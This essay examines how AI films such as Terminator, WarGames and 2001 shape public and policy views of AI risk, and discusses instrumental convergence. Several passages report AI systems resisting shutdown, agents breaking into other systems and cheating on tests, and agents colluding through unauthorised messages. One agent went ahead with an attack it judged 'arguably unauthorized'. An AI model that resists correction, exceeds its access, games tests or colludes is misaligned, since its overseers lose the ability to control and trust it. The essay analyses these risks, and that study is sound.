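In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues more generally that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, a machine will not become kind or cruel merely by becoming clever. He told Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, that people tend to picture a superintelligence as an especially clever maths nerd. The Future of Life Institute compares a superintelligence to people who build a dam over an anthill without hating the ants.

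Someone who is wrong about what makes an AI turn dangerous may also look for the wrong warning signs. A viewer who believes that only a conscious machine can be dangerous won't worry until a machine becomes conscious. She would have seen no danger in the agents that attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test.

The Royal Society offers several reasons why writers give AI a body. People regard humans as the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligent beings in human form. Fictional machines often do jobs that humans did before. Film also needs something to show on screen, preferably an actor. None of these reasons concerns where the danger lies. The Future of Life Institute points out that a misaligned superintelligence would need only an internet connection to be dangerous. The far less capable models of 2026 also needed only an internet connection to break into other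 companies' systems.

A defender of the films can reply that some of their machines already match Russell's description. One academic interviewed by Chubb and colleagues called HAL's behaviour in *2001* "an error of specification", because the system ranked the mission above the lives of the crew. Colossus prevents war by taking over the world, and the doll in *M3GAN* protects a child by killing the neighbour. The fight over the off switch in *Terminator 2* also fits Russell's remark about continued existence. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, described at the Royal Society's workshops, found that control, or the loss of it, kept recurring in films about AI. So writers do recognise the problem of control, but many of them add an awakening or a grudge to explain it.

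The political scientist Isabella Hermann thinks people misread films when they take the awakening as a forecast. *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (Hermann, 2024) summarises her argument, from a 2023 article on AI in fiction, that Skynet stands for any oppressive system that nobody can oppose. She notes that a 2020 television version of *Brave New World* replaced Aldous Huxley's human world government with an AI called Indra. She suspects that if somebody filmed Kafka's *The Trial* today, the court that prosecutes a man without telling him the charge would also be an AI.

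On this reading, the film misleads only viewers who take it literally. A viewer who leaves *The Terminator* with a lasting dislike of unaccountable institutions has learned something reasonable, though little about software. But Hermann doesn't show how many viewers read films this way, and a scene like the one where a metal skeleton climbs out of a fire may not make them think about institutions.

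Bostrom and Russell are also an imperfect standard for judging the films. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) critically re-examines the claim that superintelligence will destroy humanity or make it obsolete, and traces it to a chain of reasoning that runs from an intelligence explosion, through superintelligence, to lethal misalignment. A critic can reject that chain and still accept that a machine needs no malice to do harm. This more modest point is hardly in dispute, and it is enough to support this charge against *The Terminator*.

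### Warnings that sound like a film

Emilia Javorsky has complained that every early article about the Future of Life Institute's work had a Terminator in it. Her complaint is about credibility. It rests on the argument that when a true warning resembles a film, people take the resemblance as a reason to disbelieve it, and so ignore a warning they would otherwise have considered.

In January 2015, about 70 researchers met in Puerto Rico at an AI safety conference, and the institute then published an open letter with the restrained title *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) complained that news outlets turned this into a call to save humanity from machines. It singled out CNET and BBC News, neither of which had quoted the researchers behind the letter. Bart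 Selman of Cornell University, who contributed to the letter, told the magazine that he was worried about faulty or over-eager programs. The near-term problems at issue included a mortgage company's system that might break privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data.

After mocking headlines that evoke androids stamping on human skulls, the magazine made something like the opposite mistake and treated superintelligence as a remote puzzle for a few theorists. It had to add an update shortly after publication. Elon Musk had given the institute 10 million dollars for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the magazine admitted that it had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence. The journalist had dismissed a real concern along with the killer androids. Selman's own doubts about superintelligence probably encouraged the journalist, so the films weren't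 the only cause.

The habit of calling AI risk science fiction has lasted. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes a post in which Emma Hoes, a political scientist at the University of Zurich, announced her research on AI risk by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom". The label makes the risk sound fictional without any argument that it is.

Yudkowsky wrote that forcing the other side to begin by refuting *Terminator* would be a good way to corrupt a debate about AI. The speaker spends her time explaining what she doesn't mean, and the audience remembers the film's robot rather than her argument.

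Evidence that this happens to ordinary audiences is thin. The closest evidence comes from the Budapest students who put a machine takeover a century or two away, but people postpone other dangers too. The Royal Society's report describes how climate change, whose effects play out over decades, can seem irrelevant to daily life, and hardly anyone blames that on films. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for campaign groups or a campaign agency, agree that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They offer explanations that don't depend on films: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and can't see what the danger has to do with them.

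In one experiment, by Bingaman and colleagues, menacing pictures seemed to strengthen a warning about AI rather than make it ridiculous. But they measured support for AI, which is a blunt measure, because a person can dislike AI more and still think the warning she read is absurd. Researchers could test this better by giving readers the same article with a picture of a Terminator, a photograph of a data centre or no picture, then asking whether they believed it and when they expected the danger to arrive.

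The resemblance to films also did not keep the subject out of government for good. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how people assess risk in public debate, notes that existential risk from AI had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Without the pictures of red-eyed robots, ministers might have listened sooner, but they might equally have taken less notice, because articles with dull pictures get fewer readers.

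### Harms that are already happening

Critics most often argue that dramatic dangers distract from ordinary ones. In *Terminator won't save us*, an essay for the Berlin internet-research institute HIIG, Hermann contrasts the almighty machines of fiction with software that already does translation, logistics and recruitment. Her example of a present harm is predictive policing in the United States. A program that learns from past police data can direct officers towards the same groups they targeted before, mostly African Americans, and so continue an old injustice.

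Others say much the same about non-fiction. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, but accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out. Heffernan goes furthest. She thinks people in the AI industry fear rogue machines as a psychological defence, because they can't face their own responsibility for damage to society and the climate. It is hard to imagine what evidence would count against such a theory.

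Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the plainer version in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each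 was within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction charge were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen in the same group. The table shows the change in those ratings compared with the control group.

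| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 in February, clearly significant | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 in May, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 in May, just short of significance | +0.11, not significant |

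The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had announced 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. Only one of the six results is in the direction the charge predicts, and that was a fall of less than half a point that did not recur in the larger experiment a few weeks later. People in the June experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read.

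This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about extinction means worrying less about biased decisions. It is only indirect evidence about science fiction, because the participants read news about existential risk rather than watching films. A two-hour film may absorb people far more than five headlines do, but viewers also know that it is invented, which could weaken its effect. The survey by Nader and colleagues suggested that films might distract people from everyday dangers, but it could not show that the films were the cause.

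Stories could also distract institutions, which Hoes and Gilardi did not study. A citizen can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliament can debate two bills at once. The Royal Society's report warned that policymakers may follow popular stories, either because voters believe them or because the policymakers do, and then spend time regulating something that doesn't need it. It also warned that research money, which is limited, might go to whatever was prominent in the stories. To test whether stories distract institutions, a researcher would have to follow committee hearings, grants and newspaper space over several years, and separate the influence of films from that of scientists, companies and events.

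The critics' own priorities affect what they count as a distraction. The Royal Society announced its report with a call for more varied portrayals of AI "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". Someone who wants the public to be confident will see fear as a problem even when it is justified. But the report itself also warns against utopian stories, which can lead people to expect too much and investors to fund those expectations.

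### Stories in the training text

Another charge is that the stories could influence AI directly, whether or not audiences believe them. Companies build chatbots by training models to predict the next words in enormous collections of text, which can include stories about machines that deceive their makers and resist shutdown, along with decades of discussion of such stories. A model that has learned how fictional AIs behave might imitate them when somebody addresses it as an AI. *The Terminator* would then be a small part of the cause of what it depicts. The idea is plausible, but a model could also learn to resist shutdown because resistance helped it finish tasks in training, as Russell's argument would suggest. Scientific American describes a related effect in a study from the MIT Media Lab, where people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile exchange in which it behaved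 as they expected. That effect comes from users' expectations rather than the model's training text. To isolate the effect of the stories, researchers would have to train two models in the same way, except for removing stories about rebellious machines from one model's training text, and compare what each does when somebody tries to switch it off.

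## The case that the stories inform

Emilia Javorsky complained about the *Terminator* pictures on articles about her institute's work, but she also told Scientific American that "you can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine". Most defences of the stories start from some version of this idea. A defender can argue that *The Terminator* makes viewers think of a danger they would otherwise have missed, or helps them discuss it with people who would otherwise not listen, without treating the film as a forecast.

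### Four films as thought experiments

A thought experiment works through an imagined case to see what would follow. *Colossus* works well as one because each decision in it is reasonable. A computer without emotions won't panic, and a computer that nobody can tamper with is safe from Soviet saboteurs. But the same protection stops the owners from correcting their own machine, which is a useful point about engineering, however unlikely the rest of the film may be.

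The pressure to hand over control is also realistic. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), told the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that armed forces have an incentive to react ever faster. If a rival's machines made quick decisions, even bad ones, everyone else would have to speed up too. He compared this to stock trading, where automated systems have caused sudden crashes and people can't step in within milliseconds.

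The weakness of a thought experiment on film is that the writer decides how it turns out. One check is to compare each part of the origin story with real events, including the Cold War's warning systems, the break-ins of 2026 and published tests of whether models allow people to switch them off. In this table, "close" means something of the same kind has happened, "partly" means a much weaker version has happened, and "no" means the public record contains nothing like it.

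| Film | Maker | Purpose | Turn | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| *WarGames* | Partly | Partly | Close | Partly |
| *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2* | Close | Partly | Awakening: no. Resisting shutdown: partly | No |
| *2001* | Close | Close | Partly | Partly |

In *Colossus*, a scientist builds the machine for his government. SAGE also began with academic scientists, although a company built its computers, and companies made all the systems in the 2026 incidents. Nobody has shown that any government gave a computer sole control of its nuclear weapons, as the government in the film does. The Soviet Perimeter system came closest, but it kept officers in the bunker. The film is closer to real events in how the machine turns against its makers. Colossus and its Soviet counterpart invent their own language and cooperate against the wishes of both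 governments, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents exchanged messages that OpenAI had not allowed and cheated together. But those agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and OpenAI was able to stop them. Colossus also fires missiles to punish its makers, which no real system has done.

The government in *WarGames* replaces its launch crews because some of them would not fire. Real governments automated a good deal but kept people in the chain. This proved useful in 1983, the year the film came out, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false, partly on a gut feeling. The film's plot turn, in which the computer mistakes a game for its real job, is the closest match in the table, though Claude made the opposite mistake and took a real company for part of an exercise. The telephone line that lets a teenager into the film's computer roughly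 corresponds to the internet connection that Anthropic and its contractor left open by mistake, but the film's missiles have no equivalent.

*The Terminator* is most accurate about who makes the AI, the part critics usually fault. In the film, a company builds Skynet for the military, and in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had agreements with the Pentagon. The film exaggerates what the AI is used for, since commercial models have reportedly helped commanders identify targets but have not taken over strategic defence.

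HAL, in *2001*, is the closest match to real AI, although its story isn't military. A supplier builds it, and civilian officials use it for general work, much as American government agencies have used Claude. It goes wrong by putting the mission above the crew. One of OpenAI's agents similarly noted that its attack was "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead because it still needed a solution. HAL kills using the doors, pods and air supply it already controls. The real agents also misused ordinary access, but they took passwords and data, and nobody died.

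These grades are judgements, and a stricter marker would lower several. The method also favours the films, because anyone who compares a two-hour plot with dozens of real events will find some resemblance. *Jurassic Park* would score well on escape, though it contains no AI. A fairer test would fix the points of comparison in advance and include forgotten films. No film gets better than "partly" for its means, even on this generous marking, so the films are better at showing how a machine might go wrong than how much damage it could do.

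### Why Skynet fights the off switch

Skynet's resistance to shutdown has the strongest theoretical support of anything in these plots. In his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives", the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves. Bostrom generalized the argument in 2012. He distinguished final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal that serves almost any final goal.

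The example of the paper-clip machine that resists its manager is one case of a simple rule. Suppose a system scores *V* if it stays on and *S* if somebody switches it off. Suppose also that resistance succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*. The system does better by resisting if

*p* × (*V* − *S*) > *c*.

The final goal appears only in *V* − *S*, the difference that staying on makes. That difference is positive whether the system is making paper clips, defending a country or looking for a cure for cancer. By the same rule, a system would have no reason to resist if it had finished its task, or if resisting would set the task back too much, for instance by using up resources the task needs.

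The rule explains why Skynet resists being turned off, but not why it starts a war. A defence computer can't defend anything while it is off, and a machine that already has missiles can easily resist. However, Skynet expects Russia to fire back at the United States, the country it was built to defend, so the war would be a complete failure by its original goal. The plot makes sense only if that goal changed or Skynet's makers specified it very badly. *Terminator 2* uses the awakening to explain the war. HAL's story needs no such explanation, because HAL kills the crew for the sake of the mission it already had.

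No one has observed anything like the awakening at 2.14 on an August morning. OpenAI's o3 evaded shutdown in a few test runs without any sign that it had just become conscious, and OpenAI found that its agents' cheating became more common during an ordinary training run. These cases show that a model can resist shutdown without an awakening, but they don't confirm the theory, since the model could be acting out of a habit it picked up in training without calculating anything.

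### "AI risk is like *Terminator*"

If the film is right about the off switch, perhaps people who warn about AI should stop disowning it, as the blogger skluug (2022) argued in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*. The post responded to a podcast on which the journalist Matthew Yglesias asked his colleague Kelsey Piper whether the danger in *Terminator 2* was real. Piper answered that AI risk doesn't look much like *Terminator*, and that it was ridiculous to imagine robots developing "a deep loathing for humanity".

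According to skluug, the film and the serious warnings rest on the same two claims: people may one day build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Skynet doesn't hate anybody, either. In the first film it sees all people as a threat, and in the second it fights back when they try to unplug it. The blogger suspects that critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which an agent of the machines compares humanity to a plague.

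This is a fair correction, though skluug goes a little too far by calling the plot a case of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's argument that different final goals lead to the same instrumental ones. In that argument, survival serves a further goal, and the films never mention one that the AI could still pursue after a nuclear war.

The essay concedes that the time travel is silly and that the war is too evenly matched. A machine far cleverer than people wouldn't lose a gunfight to them, so if such a machine is the real danger, it is "worse than *Terminator*". The essay also discusses a *Vox* article by Dylan Matthews, who wrote that an AI disaster would be creepier than the film. Matthews relied partly on a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant influence over resources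 in general, with control of the military as a central example. In his scenario, then, an AI that didn't originate in the military could still end up controlling military forces, as Skynet does.

The essay also makes an argument about honesty. People deny that AI risk resembles *Terminator*, skluug thinks, because they don't want to sound crazy, but then they describe something that sounds exactly like it. Listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or the speaker is hiding something.

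Readers replied at length on the Effective Altruism Forum, and skluug quoted the best objections in *Followup on Terminator*:

- Mauricio pointed out that officials and engineers often decide in a hurry whether an idea deserves a hearing. They may dismiss one that looks silly, or assume that the speaker got it from a film.
- Gavin thought the film taught false assumptions, above all that the danger is concentrated in androids. Another reader added that the story is almost entirely about people winning physical fights with robots.
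- Anson Ho objected to the words "AI risk", which also cover biased algorithms and mass surveillance.
- Aryeh Englander, who had often explained AI risk to people, found that the comparison usually made the danger feel more real to them, and that they had no trouble setting aside the time travel. He had repeated the standard complaints about Skynet himself before he ever saw *Terminator 2*.

In response, skluug withdrew the charge of dishonesty as too idealistic and admitted to having thought only about the risk of extinction from AI with the wrong goals. The essay had also failed to mention that it was arguing against Piper's suggestion, made on the podcast, that the cigarette company Philip Morris was a better comparison. skluug still thought that extinction looked much more like *Terminator* than like a tobacco firm.

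Both sides were relying on impressions of how audiences react, and one reader sensibly proposed testing the messages. The comparison's effect may depend largely on what the listener remembers. Yglesias, in *The case for Terminator analogies*, took up the essay's argument but noted that people who saw the films once, twenty years ago, mostly remember a time-travelling android who gets into fights. For them, "it's like *Terminator*" is a reminder of the least accurate part. The comparison probably works if the speaker adds a sentence saying which part she means, but not as a headline on its own.

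### Two presidents at Camp David

Fiction could also matter by reaching a few powerful people. The best-known example is Ronald Reagan's response to *WarGames*. The usual source is the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), in his history of cyberwar, *Dark Territory*, and a New York Times article, *WarGames and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*. Reagan watched the film at Camp David on the weekend of its release. A few days later, on 8 June 1983 according to MEL Magazine, he asked at a White House meeting whether anyone had seen it. Nobody had, so he described the plot in detail while the defence experts tried not to smirk. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether somebody could really break into the country's most sensitive computers.

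Vessey came back a week later and told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think". Memos and studies followed. In September 1984, 15 months after asking the question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of the government's telecommunications and computer systems.

New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls this one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. MEL Magazine goes further and suggests that readers can thank the film's star, Matthew Broderick, for the lack of accidental nuclear wars. But both take the conversation with Vessey from Kaplan's book. The Modern War Institute at West Point summarised a talk that Kaplan gave there, which describes the same sequence of events. Because all three retellings draw on Kaplan, they don't independently confirm his account.

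If Kaplan is right, the film clearly prompted Reagan's question, because he recited its plot before asking. It is harder to say how much the film contributed to the directive. The general reported within a week that the problem was worse than the president thought, so he had probably found people who already knew about it. The film's writers had consulted one such person, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, who had warned about the security of shared computers in 1967. Through the film, his warning reached the president. Kaplan's account does not rule out that officials would have produced a similar directive later, or a weaker one, without the film.

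The episode is also weaker evidence about dangerous AI than it looks. Reagan asked about the teenager's hacking, not about whether a computer should replace the officers in the missile silos, and the directive that followed was about keeping intruders out.

Forty years later, Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain, a rogue AI called the Entity, sinks a submarine with its crew in the opening minutes. Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, had watched the film with him and said that if Biden hadn't been concerned about AI already, "he saw plenty more to worry about" (Fortune, 2023).

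Writers soon exaggerated this remark. Two days later, another article in Fortune said that the Entity had helped inspire the order. The columnist Taylor Millard wrote that it might be the only executive order ever inspired by Tom Cruise. The sentence they both quoted from Reed doesn't mention the order, and it leaves open whether Biden was worried beforehand.

The dates settle that last point. The film came out in July 2023, but according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, Reed was already in charge of the administration's AI strategy that spring, when he invited outside experts to the White House to discuss the dangers. In the months before the order, Biden's Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings and his science advisers discussed it at another two, according to the longer report in Fortune. Biden had also seen faked pictures of himself and his dog, and heard what voice-cloning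 software could do. The film may have made him slightly more worried than he already was. Unlike *WarGames*, it is not reported to have prompted a question or an inquiry.

In a third example, the philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug quotes, credits films with helping to win support for work on asteroid defence. But by Ord's account, a comet had hit Jupiter and made the news before *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* reached cinemas, so a real impact also helped win that support.

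People also tend to retell the cases that turned out well, and nobody keeps a list of presidents who saw a frightening film and did nothing, or who funded the wrong defence because of one. Reagan's question was useful because Vessey checked. Otherwise, a government would have put its resources behind the kind of generalisation from fictional evidence that Yudkowsky criticised.

### Something both sides have seen

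The political scientist Charli Carpenter, who tested the phrase "killer robots" on the public, also studied the campaigners who use it. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading figures in the campaign against autonomous weapons in depth and observed its key events. She used this evidence to develop constitutive theories of fiction's political influence, which hold that stories supply some of the terms in which people argue without deciding which side they take. Films could, for instance, make it easier for opposing camps to talk, since campaigners, officers and engineers have probably seen many of the same ones.

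The campaigners had not necessarily wanted these references. Carpenter wrote on Duck of Minerva that opponents used them first. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who favours autonomous weapons, accused the campaign of "pathos" and "hype". Nils Melzer, a legal expert, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of "demonizing" the weapons. Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, told Carpenter that science fiction was too obvious a subject to ignore. He thought it more effective to mention the films at the start, then move on to the real world.

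Citing Carpenter's study, Menadue's popular article *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* (2017) said research had shown the Terminator image to be a good way of engaging people in policy on killer robots. Interviews with campaigners can't establish that, because it is a claim about audiences. The interviews are also limited evidence of how films affected the campaigners themselves. Campaigners whose opponents accuse them of "Hollywood paranoia" have a strong reason to say that films didn't influence them, and may sincerely believe it.

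A shared reference can also hide a disagreement. A campaigner may use "Terminator" to mean a machine that kills people without a human decision, while an officer may take it to mean a machine that disobeys. The officer can then reply that his weapons follow orders, which is true but doesn't answer the campaigner's objection. Journalists used "Skynet" in similarly different ways in 2026, both for a company's system that escaped and for an army's system that followed orders. Garlasco's advice avoids this problem only if the speaker actually stops referring to the film.

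### Films and contests with a purpose

Advocates can make their own films instead of relying on Hollywood. On 12 November 2017, Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a film about tiny armed drones, according to *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The film lasts 7 minutes and 47 seconds and opens with the head of an invented company, StratoEnergetics, showing off the drones on stage, as Crowder (2017) described it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The drones recognise a face, fly up to it and set off a small explosive charge. Terrorists soon get hold of them and carry out mass killings.

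Like *The Terminator*, *Slaughterbots* gives its weapons a maker, a military purpose and means, but its drones always do what their users want and never turn on them. Because it is a story of misuse, it doesn't confuse a weapon that acts without a human decision with one that rebels. This makes it a much better example than Skynet for campaigners who want the public to picture autonomous weapons correctly.

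Near the end, Russell appears and says that the film is "more than just speculation" because it combines existing technologies, as Common Dreams (2017) reported. The release coincided with United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which ended inconclusively, but by 22 December the film had more than two million views. In 2021, the institute released a sequel just before another UN meeting on weapons, according to CHAI's *Future of Life Institute* (2021).

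Scharre, who takes the danger of a very fast automated war seriously, was unimpressed. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film effective propaganda and a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. Its polish, he wrote, helps to "gloss over its leaps of logic". Mind Matters (2018) reprinted his list of what the film assumes:

1. Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
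2. No effective defence against them will exist.
3. Governments won't be able to keep military weapons away from terrorists.
4. Terrorists will be able to launch large coordinated attacks.

Russell and colleagues published a reply, which the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes. Their main argument was that autonomy makes these weapons scalable. An attack with 10,000 piloted drones needs 10,000 pilots, but a handful of people could launch 10,000 autonomous ones. They also pointed out that manufacturers were already mass-producing small drones designed to kill people, such as the Switchblade, which has a wingspan of 0.6 metres.

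The argument about scale is sound but incomplete. Autonomy removes the need for pilots, but an attacker still has to obtain the drones, move them and get past any defences, so Scharre's second and third assumptions remain open. His doubt about the first now looks weaker in one respect, because Russia and Ukraine have used small explosive drones in enormous numbers, though mainly on the battlefield and mostly with pilots.

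Scharre's list illustrates the general objection to advocacy in story form. In an essay, Russell would have had to state the four assumptions, and a reader could have questioned any of them. The film presents them as events, and an absorbed viewer is less inclined to dispute a story. The usual checks did work in this case, because an expert listed the assumptions within six weeks and the film's makers answered him, but many viewers will never have seen that exchange. It would help if advocates published their assumptions alongside the film, although a list at the end would weaken some of the film's effect.

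The Future of Life Institute has commissioned hopeful stories too. Its *Worldbuilding competition* offered up to $100,000 for detailed pictures of a good future with powerful AI, because depictions of the future in the media are "overwhelmingly dystopian". The announcement, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, asked for worlds set in 2045, when AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work) has existed for at least five years and America, the European Union and China have kept an uneasy balance of power. Entries had to describe a plausible and aspirational future, but not necessarily the most probable one.

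About 150 teams entered the contest and twenty became finalists, according to *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest* by Wagner, himself a contestant. *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, explains that entrants had to write a timeline of how their world came about and stories of a day in somebody's life. CSER shared the second prize with colleagues from the Leverhulme Centre, which had helped the Royal Society criticise existing stories about AI. In one winning world, a central AI distributes goods fairly, and in another, people belong to digital nations without territory.

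The timeline is the most useful requirement, and it resembles the backcasting that Vicsek and Pinter recommended. To fill in every year up to 2045, an entrant must decide who stopped the dangerous projects and why rivals agreed, which people can ignore when they express only a general hope for better health care.

But the rules also required a hopeful ending, so a contestant who thought that AGI by 2040 would probably end in catastrophe could not submit that conclusion. In 2024, the institute also ran *Superintelligence Imagined*, a contest for creative works on the risks of superintelligence, with a top prize of 20,000 dollars. In both contests, the sponsor decided in advance whether the future would be hopeful or frightening.

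On the Future of Life Institute's podcast about the winning worlds, one entrant in the worldbuilding contest said they expected humanity to survive, but only because they thought AGI would arrive much more slowly than in their story. The entrant called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to develop even that fast and for people to handle it well enough to have more than a fraction of a per cent chance of survival.
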